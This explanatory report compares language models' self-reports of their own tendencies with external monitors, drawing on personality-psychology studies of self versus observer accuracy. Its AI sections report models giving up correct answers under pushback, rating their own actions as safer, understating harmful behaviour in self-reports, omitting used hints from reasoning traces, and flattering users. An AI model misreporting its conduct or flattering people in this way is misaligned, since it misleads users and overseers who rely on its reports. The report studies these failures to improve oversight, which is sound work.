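# When an external monitor knows an AI system's dispositions better than the system does

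## What it means to know a model's tendencies

Before releasing a large language model, developers test it for tendencies such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. They can directly measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back by staging the exchange many times and counting. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, it counted how many initially correct answers a model gave up once a user insisted on a different option.

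Counting how often a model behaves a certain way is practical for exam questions. It is much harder for models that work through long tasks with tools, and no set of tests covers more than a small part of the situations a model will encounter in use. So the developer may want a forecast. One way to get it is to ask the model in how many of 100 similar situations it would change its answer. Another is to use a different source, such as a second model that has seen the first one's record, or a simple average of how other models behave.

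Psychologists have studied when friends or strangers judge a person's traits more accurately than the person does. This depends partly on a trait's observability (how much it shows in behaviour others can see) and its evaluativeness (how strongly people regard it as good or bad).

A model's disposition, or tendency, is how often it acts in a given way across a stated range of situations. The range matters because a model might abandon 10% of its correct answers under user pushback in one subject and 50% in another, so any single figure depends on which subjects are included and how hard the user pushes. The target model is the one whose behaviour is being studied. Its self-report is anything it states about its own behaviour, such as a forecast, a rating of its traits or an account of what it has just done. An external monitor is anything else that predicts or judges that behaviour. It can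 be a separate model, a statistical method, or the same model in a new conversation with no record of the old one. Researchers score both the self-report and the monitor's output against a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the target model does. These roles match personality psychology's division between self-reports, informants' ratings and direct observation of behaviour, which *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) applies to language models.

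To "know" a tendency here means to predict it accurately, which doesn't imply inner awareness. Blandfort and Pawar treat the disposition as a common cause of behaviour and self-report. Together with the situation and chance, it produces the behaviour that experimenters score. It may also shape the self-report, but less directly, because the model has to interpret the question, draw on some information about itself and form an answer, which the researcher then converts into a prediction. Error can enter at every step. If a model answers "0%" to every question about caving in, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether it has no usable information about its tendency or its training discourages it from admitting to one.

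### Rates, single answers and actions just taken

A model's self-report can describe how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, its answer to one particular input, or an action it just took. The evidence differs for each, and a result for one does not automatically apply to the others.

A model's tendencies are rates across many situations, such as how often it gives up correct answers in chemistry. Predicting its response to a single input, such as whether it would change one answer after a particular objection, is a different task, which the model could in principle do by working through the case. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, improved a model's predictions about single responses but barely changed how well it reported its rates. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to predict features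 of its own next response, such as its second word. Its accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates went from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that the computation producing a response already contains information about that response, whereas no single computation contains a rate across situations.

A model reporting on an action it has just taken doesn't need to forecast anything, because it can inspect the action, but it can still misjudge it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and computer actions. The action appeared either in a user message in a fresh context or earlier in the conversation as the model's own output. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. Telling a model that it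 had written the code had little effect, so the bias came from the action's place in the conversation.

In the coding tests, where running the code settles whether it works, models rated code less accurately in the same response in which they wrote it. The chance that a model rated a working piece of code above a failing one was 0.99 in a fresh context but 0.89 in the same response. The same model did the judging both times, which is why this report counts a fresh copy of the monitored model as an external monitor.

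### What a monitor may see

Monitors differ more in what they receive than in what they are. The main possibilities are:

- past behaviour, such as the target's measured rates in other situations, from which a monitor extrapolates to the one in question;
- a transcript of what the target did in a particular case, which turns the task from forecasting into judging;
- written reasoning, the text a model produces on its way to an answer. This can omit what drove the answer: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces;
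- internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, from which a small classifier called a probe tries to read off something like confidence;
- other models' behaviour. A cross-model mean forecasts one model's behaviour by averaging the measured behaviour of others, and never consults the target.

Researchers can check a model's self-report by also asking the model a generic-agent question, which replaces "you" with capable AI agents in general and leaves everything else unchanged. If the generic answer predicts the model's behaviour as well as the self-report does, asking about "you" added no accuracy.

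A monitor's success also proves less when the monitor has information the model lacks. If an analyst with a model's full record forecasts better than the model does without that record, the developer has a good reason to use the analyst, but the model might have done as well with the same record. To find out, an experimenter has to give both the same information, so Blandfort and Pawar vary the information and the subject of the question separately.

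### Two ways of being right

Predictions can be right or wrong in two separate ways. Ordering accuracy is how well they rank situations, or models, from low to high. Level bias is how far they are above or below the true rates on average. The example here is invented and has only five situations, to keep the arithmetic simple. The average error in the last row is the average size of the misses, regardless of whether each is too high or too low.

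| Situation | True rate | Self-report | Monitor | Flat denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| E | 50% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Correlation with true rates | – | 1 | 0.8 | none |
| Level bias (points) | – | −10 | 0 | −30 |
| Average error (points) | – | 10 | 8 | 30 |

The usual measure of ordering accuracy is the Pearson correlation. It takes each figure's distance from its own column's average, multiplies the predicted and true distances for each situation, adds up the products and divides by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1. For the monitor, the products add up to 800 and the divisor is 1,000, so the correlation is 0.8. The self-report is exactly 10 points low everywhere, so its distances from its own average equal the true ones and its correlation is 1. Flat denial gives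 the same figure for every situation, so its distances are all zero and its correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar score this as zero because a constant answer doesn't rank the situations. A constant guess of 30% wouldn't rank them either, though its level bias would be zero.

Whether the self-report or the monitor is the better source depends on what the developer has to decide. If the developer has time to fix only the two worst situations, the self-report correctly picks D and E, while the monitor ranks C above D, so half the effort would go to the wrong situation. If the developer wants a person to check the model's work wherever it gives way at least 30% of the time, the monitor's figures correctly identify C, D and E, while the self-report puts C at 20% and misses it. If the model can be released only when its average rate is below 25%, relying on the self-report's average of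 20% would release a model whose true average is 30%.

A constant bias is easier to correct than a wrong ordering. Adding 10 points to every self-report in the table makes them all exactly right, but adding a constant to the monitor's estimates can't fix their order. However, someone has to measure behaviour to find the correction, and the same correction may not work elsewhere. Across Blandfort and Pawar's tests of harmful behaviour, the average understatement in self-reports ranged from 2 to 42 percentage points.

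The developer can also combine the two sources. Incremental validity is the predictive accuracy that one source adds when another is already in use. Averaging the two forecasts in the table cuts the average error from the monitor's 8 points to 5, so the self-report is worth including even though its own average error is larger. A self-report that flatly denied every tendency could not improve the ordering, because averaging it in would only halve each of the monitor's figures.

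Some studies rank situations for one model, and others rank many models on one trait. This matters because a source could be excellent at identifying the topics on which a particular model gives in but useless for telling which of two models gives in more often.

### Why the criterion must stand apart

All of these scores assume that the "true rate" column comes from somewhere other than the sources under test. If a monitor's verdicts also serve as the record of what happened, its accuracy is perfect by construction. The same problem can arise less visibly when the record merely shares a bias with one of the sources.

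Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, then had human raters and three language-model judges score samples of their writing. On responsiveness, roughly how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-report correlated 0.53 with the language-model judges but only 0.18 with the humans. A researcher who used only the model judges would have concluded that models describe this trait fairly well. No judge rated models from its own provider, so favouritism towards a company's own models does not explain the gap. Contreras treats the pattern as suggestive, since it rests on 25 models and one statistical test without correction for the others. Still, the risk of being misled applies to monitors at least as much as to self-reports, because many monitors are language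 models too.

Where possible, the criterion should be an event that needs little interpretation, such as a changed answer on a multiple-choice question or a forbidden database command. If a judge is unavoidable, it should be neither the target nor the monitor, and people should check its ratings. A monitor that learns from measured rates also needs to be tested on situations whose rates it has not seen.

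A self-report can also influence the behaviour it is meant to predict when both are measured in the same conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then tested their behaviour, sometimes within one conversation and sometimes in separate ones. For sycophancy, the correlation between self-report and behaviour was 0.47 in a shared conversation and −0.07 across separate ones. The self-reports were fairly stable between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but the behaviour was not, with a correlation of −0.02. The models acted differently with the questionnaire still in view, so the self-reports appeared accurate largely because they influenced what followed. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for any test meant to predict behaviour in deployment.

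Even an independent criterion is an estimate. With 20 answers per subject, the measured rate will typically differ by chance from a true rate of 30% by about 10 points in either direction. A perfect forecaster would therefore score a correlation below 1, and a low score may reflect noisy measurement as much as poor knowledge. In Contreras's study, the highest correlation any self-report could show was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, because the human ratings were noisy. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a similar ceiling for each model and test, and drop the cases in which noise would obscure any ordering.

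### Privileged access

The case for asking a model about itself often rests on the idea that it has privileged access, which is information about itself that a system can use but an equally informed outsider cannot. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. A person can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by outward signs.

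Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give a stricter definition for machines, under which a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that reports its states correctly without this advantage to a person whose temperature someone else takes while they sleep. The person can correctly report a fever after being shown the thermometer on waking, but so can anyone else in the room.

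In experiments run in June 2025, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, was high or low. They nearly always answered high when they had been asked for a "crazy" sentence, and they answered low when they had been asked for a factual one. Their answers followed the style of the text, which anybody could read, and they were no better at judging their own setting than other models were when shown the same sentence.

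A correct self-report is weak evidence of privileged access, because a model may predict its own behaviour from what it has learned about how AI assistants generally behave, or from a question whose wording gives the answer away. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) therefore require that the report depend on internal states beyond what the input provides, a condition they consider necessary but not sufficient for introspection. A model could also have some privileged access and still predict its own behaviour less accurately than a monitor with a long record of that behaviour.

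The standard way to separate these possibilities is the cross-prediction test, which compares how well the target predicts itself with how well another model predicts it from the same information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a version in which both models train on identical data about the target. If the target still predicts itself better, the advantage should come from information the other model cannot access. Results so far are mixed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

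## Studies of people: which traits observers judge better

Psychologists have mostly assumed that people are the best judges of their own personality. This seems natural, because people have privileged access to their own thoughts and intentions and are present for everything they do. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl note that 70% of the personality-assessment studies that one journal published in 2003 relied on self-reports alone. They also quote a reviewer who considered a person's self-ratings "the best criterion" for that person's personality. That view treats self-ratings as correct by definition, so their accuracy can't be tested.

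To see whether the public shares this view, Vazire and Mehl asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, singing and watching television. Respondents rated how accurately people predict how much they do each one, and how accurately they predict how much others they know well do it. On average, they rated self-prediction higher for all 25 behaviours, and the gap was negligible only for laughing. The typical gap was about one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of study.

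### Four days of sound recordings

Vazire and Mehl then tested the belief. They asked 80 undergraduates to rate how much they did each behaviour compared with the average person. Each student also named three people who knew them well, and 182 of these people, mostly friends and parents, filled in the same questionnaire about the student who had named them.

Vazire and Mehl measured the students' actual behaviour with a pocket recorder and small microphone, which the students wore from Friday to Tuesday. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and the wearer couldn't tell when it was on. Research assistants listened to about 300 clips per student and noted whether the student was talking, laughing, on the phone and so on. The share of clips containing a behaviour served as its true frequency. After merging two overlapping behaviours and dropping four that the recordings measured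 poorly, they had 20 left.

Across those 20, self-ratings and close others' ratings were equally accurate, with an average correlation of 0.26 each. Pooling several observers did not explain the tie, since a single friend's ratings averaged 0.23. But the two kinds of ratings were accurate about different things, as this selection shows.

| Behaviour | Self-ratings | Close others' ratings |
|---|---|---|
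| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Being at work | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Being outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The overall tie between self-ratings and close others' ratings is better supported than most of the differences on individual behaviors. Only three of the 20 differences were statistically significant. Self-ratings did better on arguing, and close others' ratings did better on attending class and talking one-on-one. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The result for arguing is especially fragile because arguments appeared in only 0.2% of clips, less than one clip per student.

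Self-ratings and close others' ratings correlated 0.38 with each other on average, so each could add information the other lacked. Adding close others' ratings to self-ratings significantly improved the prediction of seven behaviours, including phone calls, class attendance and time at work. Adding self-ratings to close others' ratings also improved the prediction of seven, including television, arguing and commuting. Only listening to music and singing were in both groups. In each direction, the second source explained an extra 4% of the variation between students on average. In a sample this small, even a useless second rating would appear to add about 1%, so the real gain is probably somewhat lower. Predictions from both sources together correlated 0.33 with behaviour on average.

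Conditions were not ideal for either the observers or the students. Many of the observers were relatives or hometown friends, who had to judge from how the student behaved elsewhere. The students rated themselves immediately before the recording started and could have acted in line with those ratings. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar effect when they questioned and tested language models within one conversation. The method also contributed to the low correlations, because four days is a short window and two raters may have different "average" people in mind.

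### The asymmetry model and its test

Vazire and Mehl made a first attempt to predict which of their 20 behaviours observers would judge better and which the person would. Eight assistants rated each behaviour for desirability, observability and how automatic it was. Only desirability made a difference, with people close to the person being judged more accurate about the more desirable behaviours. Vazire and Mehl considered this inconclusive because 20 behaviours that a microphone can pick up cover a narrow range.

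Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, then proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which is a psychological theory and has nothing to do with language models. It makes two predictions:

- people judge themselves more accurately than others judge them on traits low in observability, such as neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood);
- others judge a person more accurately than the person does on traits high in evaluativeness, such as intellect.

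Roughly, observers lack information about the first kind of trait, and people have too much at stake to judge themselves objectively on the second. Both predictions are about who should judge a trait more accurately, though everyone may judge it poorly.

The predictions conflict for a trait that is both hard to see and highly evaluative, such as insecurity. In replies to readers published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire thought that very close others, such as a spouse, were probably the best judges of such traits, which are hard for strangers and even friends to detect. So an outsider's advantage depends on who the outsider is, because even someone with no stake in the answer needs access to the evidence.

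For the test, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes the tasks used to check these ratings. Participants took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion so that the researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room, while stern experimenters filmed them. This was a version of the Trier social stress test, a standard way of making people anxious.

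Participants rated their own anxiety and related traits more accurately than friends or strangers did. Friends were more accurate than participants themselves about intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged extraversion about equally well. This fits the theory, since extraversion is easy to see and people value it less than intelligence, so neither prediction implies that one group should be more accurate.

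### Errors in both directions

The data don't support self-flattery as an explanation for the result on intelligence. Vazire wrote for the Association for Psychological Science that some participants overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their self-views had almost no relationship to reality. Close others often rated participants more favorably than participants rated themselves, but they still gave higher ratings to the people who were in fact smarter or better-looking.

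In an invented example, three people have IQs of 90, 100 and 110. Their friends estimate 100, 110 and 120, which is 10 points too high each time but in the right order. The three people estimate their own IQs at 105, 90 and 105. These self-ratings average 100, as do the true scores, so their level bias is zero, but their correlation with the true scores is also zero. A researcher who checked only the averages would conclude that the friends were biased and the self-ratings were accurate.

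Researchers can miss self-serving reports if they only check whether self-ratings are too positive on average. Vazire, in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), argues that the motives at work are varied and don't always lead to overly positive self-views. If they push different people in different directions, self-ratings can rank people wrongly even though the average stays the same. In the recording study, both the students and people close to them rated most students above average for laughing and below average for arguing and crying. The two sets of ratings were about equally flattering.

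Self-ratings may be even less accurate for social skill, another trait that people value highly. In *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures*, Heck, Brown and Chabris compared people's claims about their social skills with their results on tests of social intelligence. People who claimed more skill tended to score lower, and a second, preregistered study found the same. This is consistent with the idea that people judge themselves badly on evaluative traits, but only a comparison with observers could show that others judge them better.

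Beer and Vazire (2017) later tested the theory outside the laboratory in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*. They had 87 people wear the sound recorder for two days and collected ratings from the participants, people who knew them and strangers. Self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings both had some validity for most traits, while strangers' ratings had some for extraversion. The effects were modest. With 87 people, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.1 in either direction, so a study this size can more easily confirm that a source has some accuracy than show which of two sources is more accurate. The title describes the study as a preliminary test, which seems right, since the evidence for the two predictions still relies heavily on the 2010 experiment.

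### How far people and their observers agree

There is much more data on the related question of how closely self-ratings match observers' ratings. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled 263 samples covering about 44,000 people and sorted the results by the "Big Five" traits, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality. Among these traits, emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism, and openness covers both intellect and an interest in new experiences.

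The table gives the correlation between a person's self-rating and one observer's rating. Connelly and Ones corrected these correlations for the tendency of ratings to shift from one occasion to the next.

| Trait | All observers | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
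| Openness | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Emotional stability | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Two people can agree about a trait and both be wrong, but low agreement means at least one of them is inaccurate. Agreement is generally higher for traits that are easier to observe. Strangers' ratings match people's self-ratings most closely on extraversion, which is easy to see, and least closely on emotional stability, which is mostly hidden. Family members' ratings are much closer to self-ratings on both traits.

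Observers who spend more time with a person do not always agree much more with that person's self-ratings. Colleagues see a person most days, yet they agree with the person's self-ratings of emotional stability and conscientiousness only slightly more than strangers do. Spouses agree with self-ratings more than parents do, even though parents have usually known the person for life. On extraversion, agreement is 0.63 for spouses and 0.45 for parents, who seldom see their adult children among friends.

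Connelly and Ones attribute most of this to intimacy, but they also discuss a study that suggests another explanation. Kurtz and Sherker (2003) followed pairs of roommates who had not known each other before moving in together. After two weeks, agreement was modest on every trait except conscientiousness. By week 15, it had reached the level found among friends or family, and how well the roommates got on made no difference. Seeing someone in private may therefore explain some of the agreement that people credit to closeness.

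Agreeableness, the most evaluative of the five traits, has the lowest overall agreement. Connelly and Ones found that differences between observers explain this better than the idea that people hide their disagreeable behaviour. When they estimated how well self-ratings would match the pooled view of many observers, agreement on agreeableness rose to 0.71, close to the range of 0.72 to 0.82 for the other traits. So observers do see evidence of a person's agreeableness, but they interpret it differently, perhaps depending on how much they like the person.

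Averaging ratings from several observers makes them more reliable. Two observers' ratings of the same person typically correlated only between 0.30 and 0.45. For the average to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common standard, researchers would need about five observers if the correlation is 0.45 and ten if it is 0.30. Many studies use only one, which puts observers at a disadvantage that has little to do with what they collectively know.

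The ranking of traits varies between studies. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* (2021) reports 1,554 observer ratings of 921 people who took an online personality survey. Self-observer agreement was between 0.63 and 0.72 for four traits, including agreeableness, and 0.42 for openness. The observers opted in, so they may have been closer to the people they rated than observers in a typical study. Openness includes intellect, which people also value highly, so evaluativeness could still play a role in the low figure. It is harder to explain why agreeableness does not stand out in this sample.

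### Predicting grades and job performance

Connelly and Ones used academic achievement (usually grades) and job performance as outside criteria to find out whether self-ratings or observer ratings are more accurate when they disagree. They excluded cases in which the same supervisor had rated both an employee's personality and work. The table compares a single observer's rating with a self-rating. The two self-rating figures for grades come from earlier meta-analyses by Hough (1992) and Poropat (2009).

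| Trait | Grades: one observer | Grades: self | Job: one observer | Job: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.35 | 0.08 / −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Observers did best where personality mattered most. A single observer's rating of conscientiousness predicted both grades and job performance clearly better than the person's own rating did. Adding the self-rating to the observer's rating raised the correlation with grades only from 0.41 to 0.42, and with job performance only from 0.29 to 0.31. Adding the observer's rating to the self-rating raised the correlation with grades from 0.25 to 0.42, using the more favourable of the two self-rating figures. In the recording study,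 by contrast, each source added about as much as the other.

The comparisons in the table are less direct than they look, because the self-rating figures come mostly from different people in different studies than the observer figures. The observer figures also rest on just four to nine samples per trait. For job performance, Connelly and Ones note that a statistical correction applied only to the self-ratings probably favoured them slightly, so the observers' lead may be larger than the table shows.

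The high correlation between rated extraversion and grades may be misleading. The strongest correlations came from ratings by school principals, referees and interviewers, while friends' and classmates' ratings had much weaker and sometimes negative correlations with grades. A student who is outgoing with the principal may be ambitious as much as sociable, so the principals may have been partly rating conscientiousness.

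Most of the observers also knew the person from the setting in question. Classmates and principals predicted grades, and colleagues predicted job performance, so they may have predicted better than self-ratings because they had seen the relevant behaviour, not because outsiders judge character better. Connelly and Ones knew of only one study that separated these explanations. In a sample of 97 people, Hülsheger and Connelly (2010) found that ratings by friends from outside work still predicted job performance considerably better than self-ratings did. One small study can't settle the question, but this one suggests that familiarity with the workplace doesn't explain the observers' whole advantage.

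Observers' ratings of emotional stability predicted grades better than self-ratings did, and they predicted job performance at least as well. These results conflict less than they seem to with the asymmetry model, under which people should know their own anxieties best, because grades and job ratings don't measure anxiety. A student can be right about how anxious they feel while a teacher is right about whether the anxiety interferes with the student's work, and the teacher's judgment is more useful for predicting grades.

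Observers also have no general advantage in prediction. Connelly and Ones found that self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings predicted the first impressions people made on strangers about equally well for every trait. Combining them improved prediction. For openness, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.37 for the two sources separately and 0.44 for both together.

### What each criterion favours

Many studies before 2008 compared self-ratings with observers' ratings, and their results conflicted. Vazire and Mehl's review of these studies shows that the results depended heavily on the criterion.

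Observers' ratings tend to match people's behaviour in a laboratory better than self-ratings do. Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996) compared self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings with coders' descriptions of laboratory behaviour. The average correlation was 0.44 for acquaintances and 0.28 for self-ratings. Levesque and Kenny (1993) found that strangers who had seen a person only briefly predicted behaviour related to extraversion with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the person. In a group management exercise by John and Robins (1994), participants' ratings of their peers correlated 0.84 with those of watching psychologists, while their self-ratings correlated 0.58.

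Coders and psychologists, like acquaintances, watch from the outside and can score only what they observe. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* reports that acquaintances' ratings in the 1996 study outperformed self-ratings even on feelings of being cheated and victimised by life. Those feelings are inner states, but the coders could score them only through behaviour. A single session in a situation chosen by the experimenter may also be weak evidence of how someone usually acts.

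The choice of tasks strengthens Vazire's 2010 results. The stress test took place in a laboratory, which should have helped observers, but self-ratings of anxiety were still more accurate than observers' ratings. Friends judged intelligence more accurately than people judged their own, and it was measured by an IQ test, so no observer's impression affected the score.

Testing ratings against life outcomes avoids the artificiality of the laboratory. In studies of military recruits, Oltmanns, Turkheimer and colleagues collected ratings of personality disorders, which often involve a lack of self-awareness. Ratings by others often predicted outcomes such as early discharge better than self-ratings did. But many things besides personality affect whether someone leaves the military, and some of them depend on what other people think of the recruit. If a recruit's peers and superiors share an unfavourable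 opinion, the peers' ratings could predict discharge whether or not the opinion is fair. The same problem arises when the outcome is job performance as rated by a supervisor.

Medical outcomes are less open to this objection. Rohrbaugh and colleagues (2004) found that spouses' ratings of how well patients with heart failure could cope with the illness predicted survival over the next four years, beyond what the patients' own ratings predicted. Smith and colleagues (2007) found that spouses' ratings of a patient's hostility were associated with calcium deposits in the patient's coronary arteries, a risk factor for heart disease, while patients' ratings of their own hostility were not. These deposits don't depend on anyone's opinion of the patient. However, spouses may have noticed signs of illness and let them influence their ratings, in which case they could predict the outcome well without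 being better judges of character.

Sound recordings are independent of everyone's ratings and come from ordinary life, a combination that earlier criteria lacked. But they favour traits that can be heard. A microphone picks up conversation and television but is a poor guide to whether someone was helpful, respectful or competitive. The people coding the clips were also outsiders, like the friends and parents, which could have biased the comparison towards observers. Vazire and Mehl answer that close others form a general impression over years, as people do of themselves, and don't count incidents as a coder does. This is plausible, but the tied averages can't confirm it, because a small bias towards observers could have hidden a real advantage for the self.

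In two studies, people's judgments of themselves predicted their later self-reports better than the judgments of people who knew them. Spain, Eaton and Funder (2000) found that self-ratings of extraversion and neuroticism predicted people's moment-to-moment reports of their emotions better than acquaintances' ratings did. Shrauger and colleagues (1996) asked people and those close to them to predict events such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later the people reported what had happened, and their own predictions were more accurate. In both studies the same person supplied the prediction and the record, so someone who habitually describes themselves as cheerful or forgetful would look accurate whether or not the description was true.

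Vazire and Mehl accept that nobody can measure a conscious feeling objectively without relying on what the person reports, whereas a researcher could check a diary for a missed appointment. The evidence that people know their own feelings best therefore comes either from further self-reports or from the part of a feeling that others can see, such as nervousness in front of stern experimenters.

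## Theory: why observers can win, and which reasons apply to language models

Psychologists have several explanations for why people misjudge themselves, and these predict different errors. Vazire and Carlson (2011) attribute some blind spots to a lack of information about oneself and others to motives that distort how people see themselves. A language model could have both problems, though not necessarily for the same reasons as people do.

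### Motives, and what training could put in their place

Under the asymmetry model, people judge themselves poorly on evaluative traits because they have a stake in the answer. Their self-views are also hard to correct. Vazire reports in the essay for the National Humanities Center that small doses of feedback have had little effect on them.

People's stake in evaluative traits also makes those traits harder for observers to judge. Connelly and Ones point out that people may hide undesirable behaviour and show off desirable behaviour, so observers see fewer genuine signs of these traits. If friends still judge a person's intelligence better than the person does, then distorted self-perception must reduce accuracy more than this concealment does.

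Post-training could have the same effect on a language model as a motive. In this stage, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. If they reward reassuring answers to questions about the model, it could learn to describe itself favourably without wanting anything. This is an inference from how training works. A related experiment tested how models describe their users.

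Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small open models write messages from imaginary users with assigned traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Each model then read its messages back and judged whether the writer was warm or cold, or competent or incompetent. About half the messages came from users with the positive trait. In the first-person version, the user sent the message and then asked for the model's impression of "me". In the third-person version, the question was about "the author" of a text. Deas and McKeown ran similar tests on versions of the models without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

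The table gives the percentage of positive answers.

| Trait and model | Tuned, "me" | Tuned, "the author" | Untuned, "me" | Untuned, "the author" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, Llama-3.2 1B | 100 | 21 | 97 | 92 |
| Warmth, Llama-3.1 8B | 96 | 53 | 48 | 7 |
| Warmth, OLMo-2 7B | 99 | 68 | 100 | 99 |
| Competence, Llama-3.2 1B | 100 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| Competence, Llama-3.1 8B | 98 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
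| Competence, OLMo-2 7B | 75 | 60 | 99 | 99 |

The tuned models flattered the user. Their first-person answers matched the assigned trait only 48% to 57% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 60% to 81% for their third-person answers. The untuned models did not always favour positive answers, so Deas and McKeown suggest that post-training may bring out this bias.

The table only weakly supports this. Five of the six first-person figures for untuned models are 97% or higher, and the exception is Llama-3.1 8B on warmth. It is just as plausible that untuned models call nearly everyone warm and competent, and that tuning made them more discerning about an absent author but not about the user. The exception is also ambiguous, because the untuned Llama-3.1 8B already called far more writers warm when they asked about themselves. The tuned and untuned models also received different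 prompts, and the prompts listed the positive word first, so a habit of choosing the first option would look like flattery.

So the origin of the bias remains open, and a bias towards users may not extend to a model's descriptions of itself. But the experiment shows that a model's answer can leave out information the model has. Probes trained on the models' activations identified the assigned warmth with 80% to 90% accuracy and competence with 75% to 85%, better than the models' answers, even when those were given in the third person. The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

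### Why flattery alone does not spoil the ordering

Language models tend to understate their misbehaviour. But if the target understates it by the same amount in every situation, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour doesn't change, so something else must explain why a monitor would rank situations better than the target does.

One possibility is that the understatement varies across situations. Suppose the true rates in five situations are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and a model understates them by 0, 5, 10, 25 and 40 points. It reports 10%, 15%, 20%, 15% and 10%, which have zero correlation with the true rates. Self-flattery alone could produce this pattern if it were strongest where the behaviour is worst. Bias is uneven in people too, since some of Vazire's participants overrated their intelligence while others underrated it.

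A constant shift can also lower the correlation if it pushes figures against the end of the scale. If the model subtracts 30 points everywhere but can't report less than zero, its figures become 0%, 0%, 0%, 10% and 20%, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.88. Subtracting 50 points makes every figure zero, so the ordering is lost. The tuned models in the impressions experiment came close to this limit, where every user is rated warm and the ratings no longer separate warm users from cold ones.

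The remaining possibility is that the model has little usable information about its own tendencies. The other explanations from psychology mostly concern this.

### Invented reasons

People can be wrong about their own behaviour even when they have little reason to flatter themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

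In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon". The students were later asked to name things such as a detergent, and having memorised the pairs raised the average frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, for instance that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

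Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked why they did something consider what would plausibly cause such an action, rather than looking back at the process that produced it. They rely on theories that they mostly share with the people around them. If so, an outsider with the same theories should give the same answer. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgments. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the details.

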